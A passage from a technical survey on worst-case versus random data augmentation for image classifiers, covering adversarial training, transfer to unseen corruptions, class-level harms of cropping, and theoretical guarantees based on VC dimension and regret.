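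Kireev and colleagues tuned all the methods on the test corruptions. They report that tuning on the benchmark's separate validation corruptions gave the same results, but Mintun and colleagues point out that the validation corruptions closely resemble the test ones. Even after tuning, adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise were both less accurate on fog and contrast than ordinary training.

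### When the test searches for the worst case

All the corruption benchmarks above apply random distortions. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark that instead adjusts each distortion to cause errors in the network being tested. It uses eight kinds of visible change, including snow, warping, pixelation and overlaid coloured shapes. Networks may not train on any of them, and the score is the average accuracy over all eight.

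| Training of a ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 1.6% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 1.8% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 6.1% |
| Pixel-level adversarial, limit per colour value | 54.5% | 10.0% |
| Pixel-level adversarial, limit on total change | 56.1% | 13.9% |

DeepAugment with AugMix was the best combination on both of Mintun and colleagues' benchmarks, but it was hardly better than ordinary training against Kaufmann and colleagues' optimised distortions. Pixel-level adversarial training did best against these, though it lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points. The reversal seems to come from optimising the distortions rather than from their type. Without optimisation, results on the same distortions correlated with results on ImageNet-C, but after optimisation they were more like results for pixel-level attacks.

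Resemblance still mattered. Adversarial training with the limit on total change raised accuracy from 0% to 39.7% on distortions based on JPEG compression, which spread small changes over the whole image, but accuracy on the overlaid shapes was only 0.3%.

Combining the two kinds of training also worked better than using either alone. On CIFAR-10, the score was 15.0% with PixMix, which blends training images with pictures such as fractals, 41.4% with adversarial training, and 47.4% with both. Adding PixMix also raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%.

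DINOv2, a large transformer from 2023 pretrained on unlabelled images, scored 27.7% without adversarial training, higher than any of the ResNet-50 training methods, and kept 86.1% clean accuracy. It is much larger than ResNet-50 and was trained on far more data, so the result doesn't show which of these differences helped.

### Penalties and held-out attacks

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied networks that train on one kind of attack and then adapt as new kinds appear. Their starting network, trained on pixel changes of limited total size, was 69.7% accurate on those changes but only 2.1% accurate on slight image warps, which were not in its training data.

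They then penalised the difference between the network's raw outputs for the original and attacked images. Accuracy on warps rose to 48.2%, and accuracy on unseen colour shifts rose from 44.9% to 65.5%. Accuracy on the training attack did not change, and clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.4%. On rotations in an unseen direction, a similar penalty had also helped more than a search for hard cases.

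Their theoretical argument bounds how much two attacks can differ in the loss they cause:

$$\text{difference in loss} \le M\,(A_1 + A_2) + D$$

$A_1$ and $A_2$ are the largest changes, on average, that the first and second attacks can make to the raw outputs, $M$ is a constant that depends on the loss, and $D$ shrinks as the number of images grows. Training on the first attack with the penalty reduces $A_1$ but not necessarily $A_2$, so the bound does not guarantee robustness to an attack not used in training.

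The gains were smaller in a wider test with 12 kinds of attack. A weaker version of the penalty raised average accuracy across the attacks from 44.3% to 48.9%, and a penalty that used random noise instead of a search raised it to 49.3%. With these penalties, the share of images classified correctly under all 12 attacks rose from 0.1% to at most about 6%, so an attacker free to choose among them could still easily fool the networks.

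Adapting to a new attack also weakened protection against the old one. After further training on warps alone, accuracy on the original pixel changes fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. When the penalty was used throughout training, it fell from 69.8% to 62.2%.

Dai and colleagues also compared average-case and worst-case choices of attack, using four attacks that all appeared in training. They trained one network on whichever attack was hardest for each image, another on the average of all four, and a third on one randomly chosen attack per batch.

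| Choice of attack | Clean | Average over four attacks | Correct under all four | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61 hours |
| Average of all four | 87.8% | 54.5% | 30.4% | 52 hours |
| Random | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13 hours |

Choosing the hardest attack improved worst-case accuracy by about 7 points and did not change average accuracy. All four attacks were seen in training, so these figures do not show whether the advantage extends to new attacks.

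### Greater strength, related changes and new families

The evidence for transfer is best for moderately stronger versions of a training transformation. Training on mild snow, haze and rain improved Robey and colleagues' classifiers on severe weather. But the overfitting to a single noise strength shows that this transfer depends on training over a range of strengths. Transfer to a different kind of transformation can be limited to weak versions of it. In an earlier version of the unforeseen-adversary benchmark, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training on pixel changes seemed to protect a network against slight warps but not against large ones.

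Training on stronger changes can make a network less robust to unseen ones. Kang and colleagues raised the limit on each pixel's change during training from 4 to 32 steps. They scored robustness to each attack on a scale where 100 matches networks trained on that attack. Robustness to the training attack rose from 72 to 88, but average robustness to six other attacks fell from 42 to 32.

Robustness transfers partially to unseen transformations from the same family as a training transformation, but results conflict. Geirhos and colleagues found no transfer between salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise. Ford and colleagues, however, found that training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on impulse noise, a close relative of salt-and-pepper noise, from 53.3% to 81.5%. They varied the strength of their noise and used an easier dataset, either of which might explain the difference.

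There is little evidence that training on one family of transformations helps with an unrelated family. Training on a single family gave roughly zero benefit on other families on ImageNet, and training on noise reduced accuracy on fog. The methods that kept a substantial gain on dissimilar corruptions, AugMix and DeepAugment, both use broad random sets of transformations. Worst-case training has its clearest advantage when the test also searches for the worst case, and even then it helps mainly with distortions that resemble those used in training.

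## When does training on the hardest transformation do harm?

Training on the hardest transformation does harm when that transformation removes the information needed to identify the label, or when it is so strong that learning it reduces the network's accuracy on ordinary images. Random augmentation can cause the same damage, but it applies extreme transformations less often than a worst-case search does. Average accuracy can hide such damage. Random cropping, for example, raises average accuracy on ImageNet but has lowered accuracy in some classes by more than 20 percentage points.

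### Transformations that change the label

A half-turn makes a 6 look like a 9, and extreme darkening makes any photograph black. Such transformations produce a high loss, so a worst-case search tends to select them.

Suppose that 5% of the transformations in a ten-class problem turn the image black. The network can't tell black images apart, so if the classes are equally common, its average loss on them cannot fall below $\ln 10$, about 2.3. Once the network's loss on recognisable copies is well below that, worst-of-10 keeps a black copy whenever it draws one, so 40% of the copies it trains on are black, compared with 5% under random augmentation. An exhaustive search would train almost entirely on black copies, and the worst-case loss would no longer distinguish good classifiers from useless ones.

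A 9 with the label "6" trains the network to make a mistake, whereas a black image just contains no information about its class. *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) proves that such mislabeled copies cause errors under any augmentation, random or not. The theorem uses squared error and assumes that the network fits every transformed copy perfectly. Such a network reproduces each copy's training label, so it is wrong about any copy whose correct label is different.

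### How to keep the label unchanged

Nobody can check during training whether a person would still give every transformed image its original label, so worst-case methods rely on approximations. The simplest is to limit transformation strengths in advance, as Adversarial AutoAugment does. PointAugment instead caps the loss that a transformed image may reach, and OnlineAugment penalises changes that are not smooth or are hard to reverse.

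Suzuki (2022), in *TeachAugment*, uses a second network, the teacher, to judge whether an image is still recognisable. The search looks for the augmentation $a$ that maximises

$$\text{mean over images of}\ \left[L_{\text{classifier}}(a(x)) - L_{\text{teacher}}(a(x))\right]$$

Suppose a rotated image has a loss of 2.0 for the classifier and 0.3 for the teacher, while a black image has a loss of 2.3 for both. A search that uses only the classifier's loss would select the black image. Subtracting the teacher's loss gives the rotated image a score of 1.7 and the black image a score of 0, so the search would select the rotated image instead.

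The teacher's parameters are a moving average of the classifier's. A small neural network generates the transformations from random numbers, and its training alternates with the classifier's. The network learns one way of transforming the whole dataset, so the method is closer to a shared worst case than to worst-of-k.

Suzuki compared objectives on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the same classifier and the same transformation network. The table shows error rates on clean images.

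| Objective of the search | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No search, standard augmentation | 3.1% | 18.4% |
| Highest loss, no constraint | 3.6% | 19.4% |
| Highest loss with a cap, as in PointAugment | 2.9% | 17.5% |
| Highest loss with a teacher | 2.5% | 16.8% |

Maximising the loss without a constraint gave worse results than not searching at all. Suzuki attributes this to unrecognisable images, which this transformation network produces easily because it can in principle give an image any colours. The original Adversarial AutoAugment, with transformation strengths limited by hand, reached 1.9% and 15.5%, although it also trained on several copies of each image per batch. Maximising the loss can therefore work if the transformations keep images recognisable.

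Even with the teacher, using ordinary cross-entropy in the search gave an error of 18.7% on CIFAR-100, slightly worse than standard augmentation. A version of the loss whose gradient stays large when the classifier is confident reduced the error to 17.4%, and further techniques to stabilise training reduced it to 16.8%.

TeachAugment also did not clearly improve on random augmentation. Its error rates were 2.5% on CIFAR-10, 16.8% on CIFAR-100 and 22.2% on ImageNet, compared with 2.7%, 16.7% and 22.4% for RandAugment, which draws operations at random from a list. Training with TeachAugment takes about three times as long as standard training.

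A teacher is only a rough substitute for a person. It may reject a valid transformation that it has not yet learned to recognise. A moving-average teacher also learns indirectly from the transformed copies, so if the classifier starts to label upside-down 6s as "6", the teacher could come to accept them.

Another approach keeps the strong transformation but makes the label less certain, for example by setting the target to 70% "dog" for a heavily cropped dog. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) found that lowering the label's confidence as the transformation gets stronger helps when one kind of transformation dominates, but not when training mixes many kinds. Worst-case searches that keep selecting one extreme transformation might therefore benefit from this approach.

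### The best level of hardness

Transformations that preserve the label can still be too hard. The most detailed evidence comes from a different setting, pixel-level adversarial training, to which Li and Spratling (2023) added random augmentation in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*. They applied a transformation such as a rotation to each training image, then a small worst-case pixel change. By "robustness" they mean accuracy under pixel attacks, not on unseen transformations.

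Adversarial training tends to overfit, so that robustness on test images falls late in training while it still rises on training images. Li and Spratling studied how two properties of augmentation affect this decline:

- **Hardness** is how much the augmentation reduces the robustness of a network that did not train on it.
- **Diversity** is how much the augmentation varies in its types of transformation, the part of the image it changes, or its strength.

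Li and Spratling trained networks on one transformation at a time, at a fixed strength, to vary hardness alone. The results fell into roughly three phases. At low hardness, a few transformations improved both clean accuracy and robustness. At higher levels, clean accuracy fell while robustness continued to rise. Beyond a certain point both fell, even though overfitting continued to decrease. They attribute this to the network's limited capacity to fit increasingly difficult images.

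The best level depended strongly on the network. Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, worked best with a square of 8 by 8 pixels (6% of a CIFAR-10 image) for a small network and 20 by 20 pixels (39%) for a larger one. The table shows results for the same two networks trained with Cutout combined with TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation at a random strength.

| Network | Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robustness |
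|---|---|---|---|
| Small (0.5 million parameters) | Flips and crops | 79.0% | 43.8% |
| Small | TrivialAugment | 73.4% | 41.9% |
| Larger (11 million parameters) | Flips and crops | 84.0% | 42.5% |
| Larger | TrivialAugment | 82.3% | 48.6% |

The harder augmentation, TrivialAugment, reduced the small network's robustness and raised the larger one's by 6 points. Most of that gain came from preventing the decline in robustness late in training. When training stopped at the most robust point, the larger network reached 48.2% with flips and crops and 48.8% with TrivialAugment.

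Increasing diversity did no comparable harm. When Li and Spratling drew from up to ten types of transformation of similar hardness, clean accuracy and robustness both rose with the number of types. Varying the strength around a constant average improved clean accuracy for almost every transformation, though it clearly improved robustness for only three. The benefit of varied strengths is consistent with the AugMax experiments, where searching for hard strengths gave poor results.

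### A search with a limit on hardness

Li, Qiu and Spratling (2023), in *AROID*, used these findings to design a search, again for pixel-level adversarial training. A separate network chooses transformations for each image and learns to maximise

$$V - \lambda S$$

$V$ is how much a pixel attack raises the classifier's loss on the transformed image. $S$ is how much the transformation raises the loss of a fixed network trained without augmentation, so it penalises images that have become hard to recognise. $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. A further diversity term stops the search from using only a few transformations.

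The researchers removed each part in turn on CIFAR-10:

| Search | Clean accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.7% | 50.6% |
| Without the reward for hardness, $V$ | 83.5% | 50.0% |
| Without the penalty for unrecognisable images, $S$ | 82.0% | 49.4% |
| Without the diversity term | 73.9% | 22.5% |

Removing the limit on hardness did more harm than removing the reward for it. The large drop without the diversity term overstates the value of variety, because the search collapsed to the same few transformations. Increasing the weight of the diversity term above its normal level had no clear benefit. Robustness rose and then fell as $\lambda$ increased, so too little hardness also did harm.

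With its limits in place, AROID's search did better than drawing uniformly from the same transformations, which gave 81.0% clean accuracy, 3.7 points below AROID, and lower robustness. AROID also raised accuracy on the common corruptions of CIFAR-10-C to 80.6%, compared with 78.4% for TrivialAugment and 76.7% for flips and crops. Not all of these corruptions were unseen, since AROID's transformations include brightness and contrast changes.

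The advantage depends on the amount of training data. AROID raised robustness by 3.7 points over flips and crops when a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, but by only 0.2 points when training also used 50 million synthetic images. Li and colleagues explain that the extra images had already prevented most of the overfitting.

### Affinity and diversity in ordinary training

Gontijo-Lopes, Smullin and colleagues (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Data Augmentation*, looked for a similar balance in ordinary training, using more than 200 random augmentations each on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They define two measures:

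$$\text{affinity} = \frac{\text{accuracy on transformed images}}{\text{accuracy on original images}}$$

$$\text{diversity} = \frac{\text{final training loss with the augmentation}}{\text{final training loss without it}}$$

Affinity is the accuracy on transformed images of a network trained without the augmentation, divided by its accuracy on original images. If these accuracies are 72% and 90%, the affinity is 0.8. Diversity here measures how hard the augmented data are to fit, not how many kinds of transformation they contain. Worst-case selection would therefore tend to raise diversity even with only one kind of transformation.

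Neither measure predicted clean accuracy by itself. Rotating half of the CIFAR-10 images by 45 degrees had an affinity below 0.83 but improved accuracy by more than two points, so an augmentation can shift the data considerably and still help. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also varied the probability of rotating an image by 60 degrees from 10% to 90%. Affinity fell steadily as the probability rose, but accuracy was highest at an intermediate value, so training almost entirely on rotated images was worse than mixing in more upright ones.

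They also compared augmentations in pairs. In 99.1% of pairs on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on ImageNet, the augmentation with the higher accuracy also had higher affinity, higher diversity or both. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 75% of pairs would meet this condition if the two measures were unrelated to accuracy and to each other. Every pair would meet it, regardless of accuracy, if higher affinity always came with lower diversity.

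### Class-level losses from random cropping

An augmentation can suit most classes but be too strong for a few. Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet using random crops, with minimum crop areas ranging from 100% of the image down to the usual 8%. As the minimum fell, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

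Cropping appears to remove the evidence for a label sooner in some classes than in others. Trained networks could recognise some classes from 8% of the picture, but accuracy on others began to fall once a crop kept less than about half. Classes differed in similar ways in how well they tolerated cutout and colour changes. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends this finding to augmentations that blend several pictures.

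Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters and does not alter the images, also affected classes unequally, so label changes are not the whole explanation.

*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) found that faulty labels exaggerate the problem. Many ImageNet pictures have several reasonable labels, but the dataset accepts only one. For the 50 classes that strong cropping harmed most, accuracy fell by about 5 points with the original labels, but by 1 point when any reasonable label counted as correct. When any reasonable label counted, accuracy on "barn spider" was highest with the strongest cropping.

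Some of the remaining errors come from interactions between classes. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel, and training on it with the label "car" trains the network to classify wheels as cars, which lowers accuracy on the separate class "wheel". In the most affected classes, about 53% of the confusions were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 10% were between unrelated ones, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

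This mechanism may explain why the classes that cropping harmed did not recover when Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping them. In the example, wheels would no longer be cropped, but crops of cars would still cause the confusion. Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened cropping for the classes that the network had begun to predict too often, such as "car". The table shows accuracy with the original labels.

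| Cropping | All classes | 50 most harmed classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for all classes | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| Mild for all classes | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Weaker for 50 over-predicted classes | 76.7% | 56.3% |

Their method recovered almost half of the accuracy difference between strong and mild cropping on the harmed classes, while average accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. They seem to have chosen the cropping strengths and measured the results on the same images, which may make the gain look slightly larger than it is. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) proposes another remedy, based on a two-player game, and reports that with this method augmentation caused a smaller increase in the range of accuracy across classes.

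### Class-level losses from adversarial training

Pixel-level adversarial training also affects some classes more than others. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with worst-case pixel changes. They then tried to reduce the side effects with label augmentation, which trains the network, using extra outputs, to predict the type of transformation as well as the object. The table shows error rates and their standard deviation across classes, which measures how unequal they are.

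| Training | Clean error | Standard deviation across classes | Common corruptions | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.9% | 15.7 | 58.1% | 94.1% |
| Adversarial | 32.2% | 17.8 | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Adversarial with label augmentation | 26.7% | 16.8 | 66.4% | 32.7% |

Adversarial training increased the average clean error by 11 points and the standard deviation by 2. Label augmentation undid about half of each increase. Even so, both adversarially trained networks made more errors on common corruptions than the ordinary network.

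The low error under attack in the last row is suspicious. In the AROID experiments, a newer type of network still misclassified 59.6% of ImageNet images under pixel changes about half as large, though the set of attacks was stronger. The additional outputs may have made the attack less effective without making the network more robust. Li and Spratling describe a similar case, in which a network trained with AutoAugment appeared very robust until they tested it with a more reliable attack.

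None of these class-level experiments used worst-of-k on transformations such as crops or rotations. If the transformation set included crops, a worst-case search would probably select misleading crops more often than random augmentation does, because a crop that shows only a wheel but is labeled "car" has a high loss. Whether this would widen the differences between classes is an open question.

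### The same augmentation on different datasets

Even a transformation that preserves the label can help on one dataset and do harm on another. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, tested the individual operations in RandAugment on six datasets. In each test, some property of the images, such as an object's colour or the hospital that produced a tissue sample, took values absent from training. For each operation, they trained networks on images that they randomly either transformed with that operation or left unchanged.

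No operation gave a strong improvement on every dataset. Inverting the colours helped on dSprites and Shapes3D, two datasets of computer-generated shapes, but did harm on MPI3D (objects on a robot arm), SmallNORB (photographs of toys) and iWildCam (wildlife photographs). Changing the colour balance helped on most datasets but lowered accuracy on Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from several hospitals.

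Wiles and colleagues conclude that augmentation works best when it imitates variation found in the data, and that other transformations may waste the network's capacity. It can be difficult to judge in advance which transformations will help. In Camelyon17, for example, hospitals stain their samples differently, so varying the colours in training could prepare the network for a new hospital, but it could also remove useful evidence if colour helps to identify tumours.

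These experiments used random augmentation, but the problem could be worse with a worst-case search, which picks the operations that give the network the highest loss, whether or not they resemble anything in the test data. On a dataset where inverted images are hard but irrelevant, worst-case training could select inversion repeatedly, while random augmentation would use it no more often than any other operation.

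## What does theory guarantee about unseen transformations?

Without further assumptions, theory guarantees nothing about transformations not used in training. Montasser and colleagues prove that minimising the shared worst case on enough training images gives nearly the lowest possible worst-case error on new images, but only for the transformations used in training. They also show when average-case and worst-case training produce the same classifier and when either can produce a poor one. A separate analysis based on flat minima covers unseen changes, but its error bound is too loose to guarantee robustness to any large change.

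### VC dimension

The more flexible a class of classifiers is, the more training images a guarantee requires. For problems with two labels, the standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) defines it as the size of the largest set of images that the class can shatter. A class shatters a set if, for every way of assigning the two labels to its images, some classifier in the class produces that assignment.

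Suppose a classifier labels a picture "day" if its average brightness is above some threshold and "night" otherwise. Moving the threshold can give any single picture either label. But no threshold labels the darker of two pictures "day" and the brighter one "night", so the VC dimension is 1.

Transformations can make a class of classifiers more flexible. If a brightness threshold that picks out bright pictures can be applied to either a picture or its negative, it can also pick out dark pictures. All four ways of labelling two pictures are then possible, so the VC dimension rises to 2. Montasser and colleagues use the VC dimension of the combined class, which contains every rule of the form "apply a transformation, then classify".

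### The guarantee for the shared worst case

Write $\text{err}_T(h)$ for the probability that classifier $h$ mislabels a new image after transformation $T$. Let OPT be the lowest worst-case error that any classifier in the class can reach. The learning rule picks the classifier $\hat h$ whose highest training error over all transformations is lowest. Montasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

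$$\max_T \text{err}_T(\hat h) \le \text{OPT} + \varepsilon$$

if the number of training images is at least of the order of

$$\frac{V + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $V$ is the VC dimension of the combined class. The proof has three steps:

1. Each pair of a transformation and a classifier is one member of the combined class. With this many images, a standard result therefore puts the training error of every pair within $\varepsilon$ of its true error, for all pairs at once.
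2. The best possible classifier has a worst-case training error of at most $\text{OPT}+\varepsilon$, and $\hat h$ does at least as well on the training images.
3. The true error of $\hat h$ is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than its training error, so it is at most $\text{OPT}+2\varepsilon$. Starting with half the value of $\varepsilon$ removes the factor of 2 and changes only the constant in the number of images.

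If OPT is 10% and $\varepsilon$ is 2%, each transformation in the set causes errors on at most 12% of new images. The theorem does not bound the per-example worst case, because different transformations can cause errors on different images. It also assumes that training finds the exact minimum, which no practical method for neural networks guarantees.

### Why linear transformations need not require more data

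With a finite set of transformations, the amount of training data needed grows only slowly as the set gets larger. Each transformation allows a limited number of labellings of the training images, and the combined class allows at most that many times the number of transformations. The VC dimension therefore grows at most with the logarithm of the size of the set. The base-2 logarithm is about 10 for the grid of 775 rotations and shifts and about 39 for Volpi and Murino's 400 billion colour chains.

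Even infinitely many linear transformations may not increase the requirement. A transformation is linear if every new pixel value is a weighted sum of the old ones, as in rotation, shifting and blurring. For example, shifting the three-pixel picture $(a, b, c)$ to the right gives $(0, a, b)$. A unit in the network's first layer with weights $(2, 5, 7)$ computes $5a + 7b$ from the shifted picture, and a unit with weights $(5, 7, 0)$ computes the same number from the original. Shifting the picture and then classifying it is therefore equivalent to classifying the original with different first-layer weights. If the class of networks already contains the one with those weights, combining the class with the transformation does not enlarge it.

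This argument requires a first layer that can use any weights. Montasser and colleagues include convolutional networks and transformers in their result, but a convolutional layer applies the same small filter everywhere, so it cannot represent every weighted sum. The proof as given does not account for this restriction.

Nonlinear transformations can increase the number of images needed without limit. For any number $k$, Montasser and colleagues construct a class with VC dimension 1 and a set of transformations whose combined VC dimension is at least $k$. Any method that must choose a classifier from the original class then needs a number of images proportional to the combined VC dimension, even though a perfect classifier exists. Requiring success on most transformations instead of all can reduce the data needed.

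If the transformation is itself a neural network, such as a simple snow generator, combining it with the classifier gives a deeper network. The VC dimension of a ReLU network with $L$ layers and $W$ parameters is at most on the order of $LW \log W$. For ten layers and a million parameters, that is about 140 million before any constant factor. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the theorem would require about 55 billion images. The theorem is therefore more useful for understanding how the data requirement grows than for deciding how many images to collect.

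### When the two objectives agree

If some classifier is right on every transformed image, average-case and worst-case training have the same goal. The average error is

$$\sum_T q_T\,\text{err}_T(h)$$

where $q_T$ is the probability of drawing transformation $T$. Errors cannot be negative, so if every $q_T$ is positive, the sum is zero only when every error is zero. The worst-case error is then zero too, whether images share a transformation or not.

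Montasser and colleagues show that in this case a single run of ordinary training on all transformed copies is enough, provided it reaches zero training error. The number of images needed is of the order of

$$\frac{V\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

which grows more slowly than the general requirement as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Yang and colleagues' theorem about rotations described a related case, in which one network minimises both clean and worst-case loss.

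A low average error does not guarantee a low worst-case error. With 775 equally likely transformations, the average error is only 0.1% if a network has an error of 77.5% on one of them and none on the rest. Random augmentation also samples only some of the transformed copies, so a network can fit everything it has trained on and still fail on a rare transformation in the set.

### When the two objectives prefer different classifiers

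Suppose no classifier is perfect and training must choose between these two:

| Classifier | Rotation | Blur | Contrast | Average error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| B | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

With equal weights, average-case training selects A and worst-case training selects B. The better choice depends on how common contrast changes are when the classifier is used. A makes fewer errors if they are as common as each of the other two transformations, but B makes fewer if they make up more than 40% of the images, because 30% of 40% is 12%.

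So changing the weights can make ordinary average-case training choose B. Montasser and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm that minimises the shared worst case over a finite set:

1. Give every transformation the same weight.
2. Draw images and transformations according to the weights, and train a classifier on them in the ordinary way.
3. Multiply each transformation's weight by $e^{\eta\,\text{err}}$, where err is the new classifier's error on it, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
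4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $8\ln|\mathcal{T}|/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, where $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of transformations.

For each prediction, the algorithm then uses a classifier drawn at random from all the rounds. With this number of rounds, the step size $\eta$ equals $\varepsilon$.

In the example, with $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the algorithm runs for 3,516 rounds. Training produces A in the first 20 rounds, each of which raises the weight of contrast by about 1.5% relative to the others. The weight then passes 40%, and training produces B in every later round. The random mixture of all the classifiers has a worst-case error of 12.1%, close to the 12% for B alone.

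The algorithm uses only ordinary training runs, but it needs many of them. For the grid of 775 rotations and shifts, the same precision would take about 21,000 complete runs. Volpi and Murino's related method, which keeps a growing list of harmful chains, needs less computation because it continues to train one network instead of starting again each round, but it lacks this guarantee.

### When the worst case cannot tell good from bad

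Worst-case training can also make the poorer choice. Montasser and colleagues give an example with three classifiers and three transformations:

| Classifier | $T_1$ | $T_2$ | $T_3$ | Average error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1% | 1% | 49% | 17% | 49% |
| D | 1% | 49% | 49% | 33% | 49% |
| E | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

No classifier does well on $T_3$, which might turn every picture almost black, so all three classifiers tie in the worst case. Worst-case training may therefore return E, which does little better than guessing between two labels. Average-case training would choose C, which is clearly the best.

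One fix is to choose the classifier that keeps its training error at or below $\varepsilon$ on the most transformations, instead of minimising the highest error. With $\varepsilon$ at 3%, C meets this threshold on two transformations, D on one and E on none, so the rule chooses C. With enough data, if any classifier has a true error of at most $\varepsilon/3$ on $k$ transformations, the chosen classifier has a true error of at most $3\varepsilon$ on at least $k$. In this example, the guarantee is at most 9% error on at least two transformations, which only C achieves.

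This rule is useful when nobody knows which transformations a classifier can handle, and it can give more weight to the important ones. But the count changes only when an error crosses the threshold, so gradient-based training cannot minimise it directly. If the threshold is 3%, for example, reducing an error from 49% to 10% leaves the count unchanged.

The other repair is to minimise worst-case regret, an objective that comes from Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. Regret is a classifier's error on a transformation minus the lowest error that any classifier in the class reaches on it:

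$$\text{regret}_T(h) = \text{err}_T(h) - \min_{h'}\text{err}_T(h')$$

On $T_3$ the lowest possible error is 49%, so all three classifiers have zero regret there. The highest regret is 0 for C and 48 points each for D and E, so the rule selects C.

Agarwal and Zhang designed regret for data with different amounts of noise. In their example, a method must choose one guess, 0.3 or 0.6, for the means of two sources. One source always gives 0.1, and the other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Squared error on the second source is at least 0.25 for any guess because its values vary. That source therefore determines the worst-case error, which is 0.26 for a guess of 0.6 and 0.29 for 0.3, so minimising worst-case error picks 0.6. Regret is the error beyond that of the better guess for each source. Minimising the highest regret picks 0.3, with a regret of 0.03 compared with 0.21 for 0.6.

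TeachAugment's search makes a similar correction for each image when it subtracts a teacher network's loss from the classifier's.

Regret can also choose badly, as another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples shows:

| Option | Error on source 1 | Error on source 2 | Worst-case error | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0% | 100% | 100% | 60 points |
| G | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50 points |
| H | 51% | 40% | 51% | 51 points |

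Minimising regret selects G, although H is 50 points better on source 2 and only one point worse on source 1. This happens because F, which does perfectly on source 1 but fails completely on source 2, sets a standard for source 1 that no balanced option can meet. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that overfitting could cause this in practice.

Montasser and colleagues extend their guarantee and reweighting algorithm to regret, which is a classifier's error on a transformation minus the lowest possible error on that transformation. The algorithm first trains a separate classifier for each transformation to estimate the lowest possible error, then reweights the transformations by their estimated regret. For the grid of 775 transformations, this adds 775 training runs.

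### Nothing constrains the classifier outside the set

All these guarantees, like Wang and colleagues' bound on worst-case error, apply only to new images under the transformations used in training. Montasser and colleagues show how training can fail on other transformations, using a single example at position 5 on a number line. Its label is negative, and stays negative however far to the right a transformation moves it. Training on any finite number of these shifts can produce a rule that labels the example negative up to the largest training shift and positive beyond it. This rule makes no errors on the training shifts but is wrong on every larger one. A more thorough search among the training shifts would not reveal the problem.

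Their experiment does not test unseen transformations either. It uses strings of +1s and −1s instead of images. In one task, a small network is trained on 7,000 of the 262,144 possible strings of length 18 to tell whether a string contains an even or odd number of −1s. Reordering a string leaves the answer unchanged, so the researchers replace each training string that the network classifies correctly with a random reordering. The test strings are uniformly random and remain so after reordering, so the error is the same under every reordering and the worst case equals ordinary test error. The experiment can show whether augmentation helps a network learn from few examples, but not whether worst-case training is more robust than average-case training.

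### What would extend a guarantee to unseen transformations

The simplest extra assumption is resemblance. Suppose that replacing some training transformation $T$ with an unseen one, $U$, changes the classifier's answer on at most a share $\beta$ of images. Only those images can turn from right to wrong, so

$$\text{err}_U(h) \le \text{err}_T(h) + \beta \le \max_{T'}\text{err}_{T'}(h) + \beta$$

If the worst-case error is 12% and $\beta$ is 3%, the error on the unseen transformation is at most 15%. This gives worst-case training a theoretical advantage, because the bound holds even if we don't know which training transformation resembles the new one. To bound the error on a particular transformation using the average error, we have to divide the average by that transformation's probability. With 775 equally likely transformations, the bound is 775 times the average error. The hard part is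 showing that $\beta$ is small. Mintun and colleagues' distance between transformations is a rough practical guide but does not bound $\beta$.

A guarantee for transformations stronger than those in training requires an assumption about repeated steps. A 60-degree rotation is six 10-degree rotations in a row. If each step changes the model's answer on at most 1% of images, all six together change it on at most 6%. But the 1% limit must also hold for images that earlier steps have already rotated, and training on rotations of up to 10 degrees doesn't test that.

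Other assumptions concern how the data arise. *GRIT* (2025) analyses linear predictors and assumes that some feature directions are stable, while others vary between conditions without affecting the label. Its bound on the loss in new conditions adds the loss in the training conditions, the effect of changes in the stable features, and the effect of changes in the unstable ones. The last term depends on the size of the change and on the predictor's sensitivity to the unstable directions. Training with pairs of examples that differ only in those directions can reduce this sensitivity. If the sensitivity falls to zero, the last term vanishes, even for changes much larger than those in the pairs.

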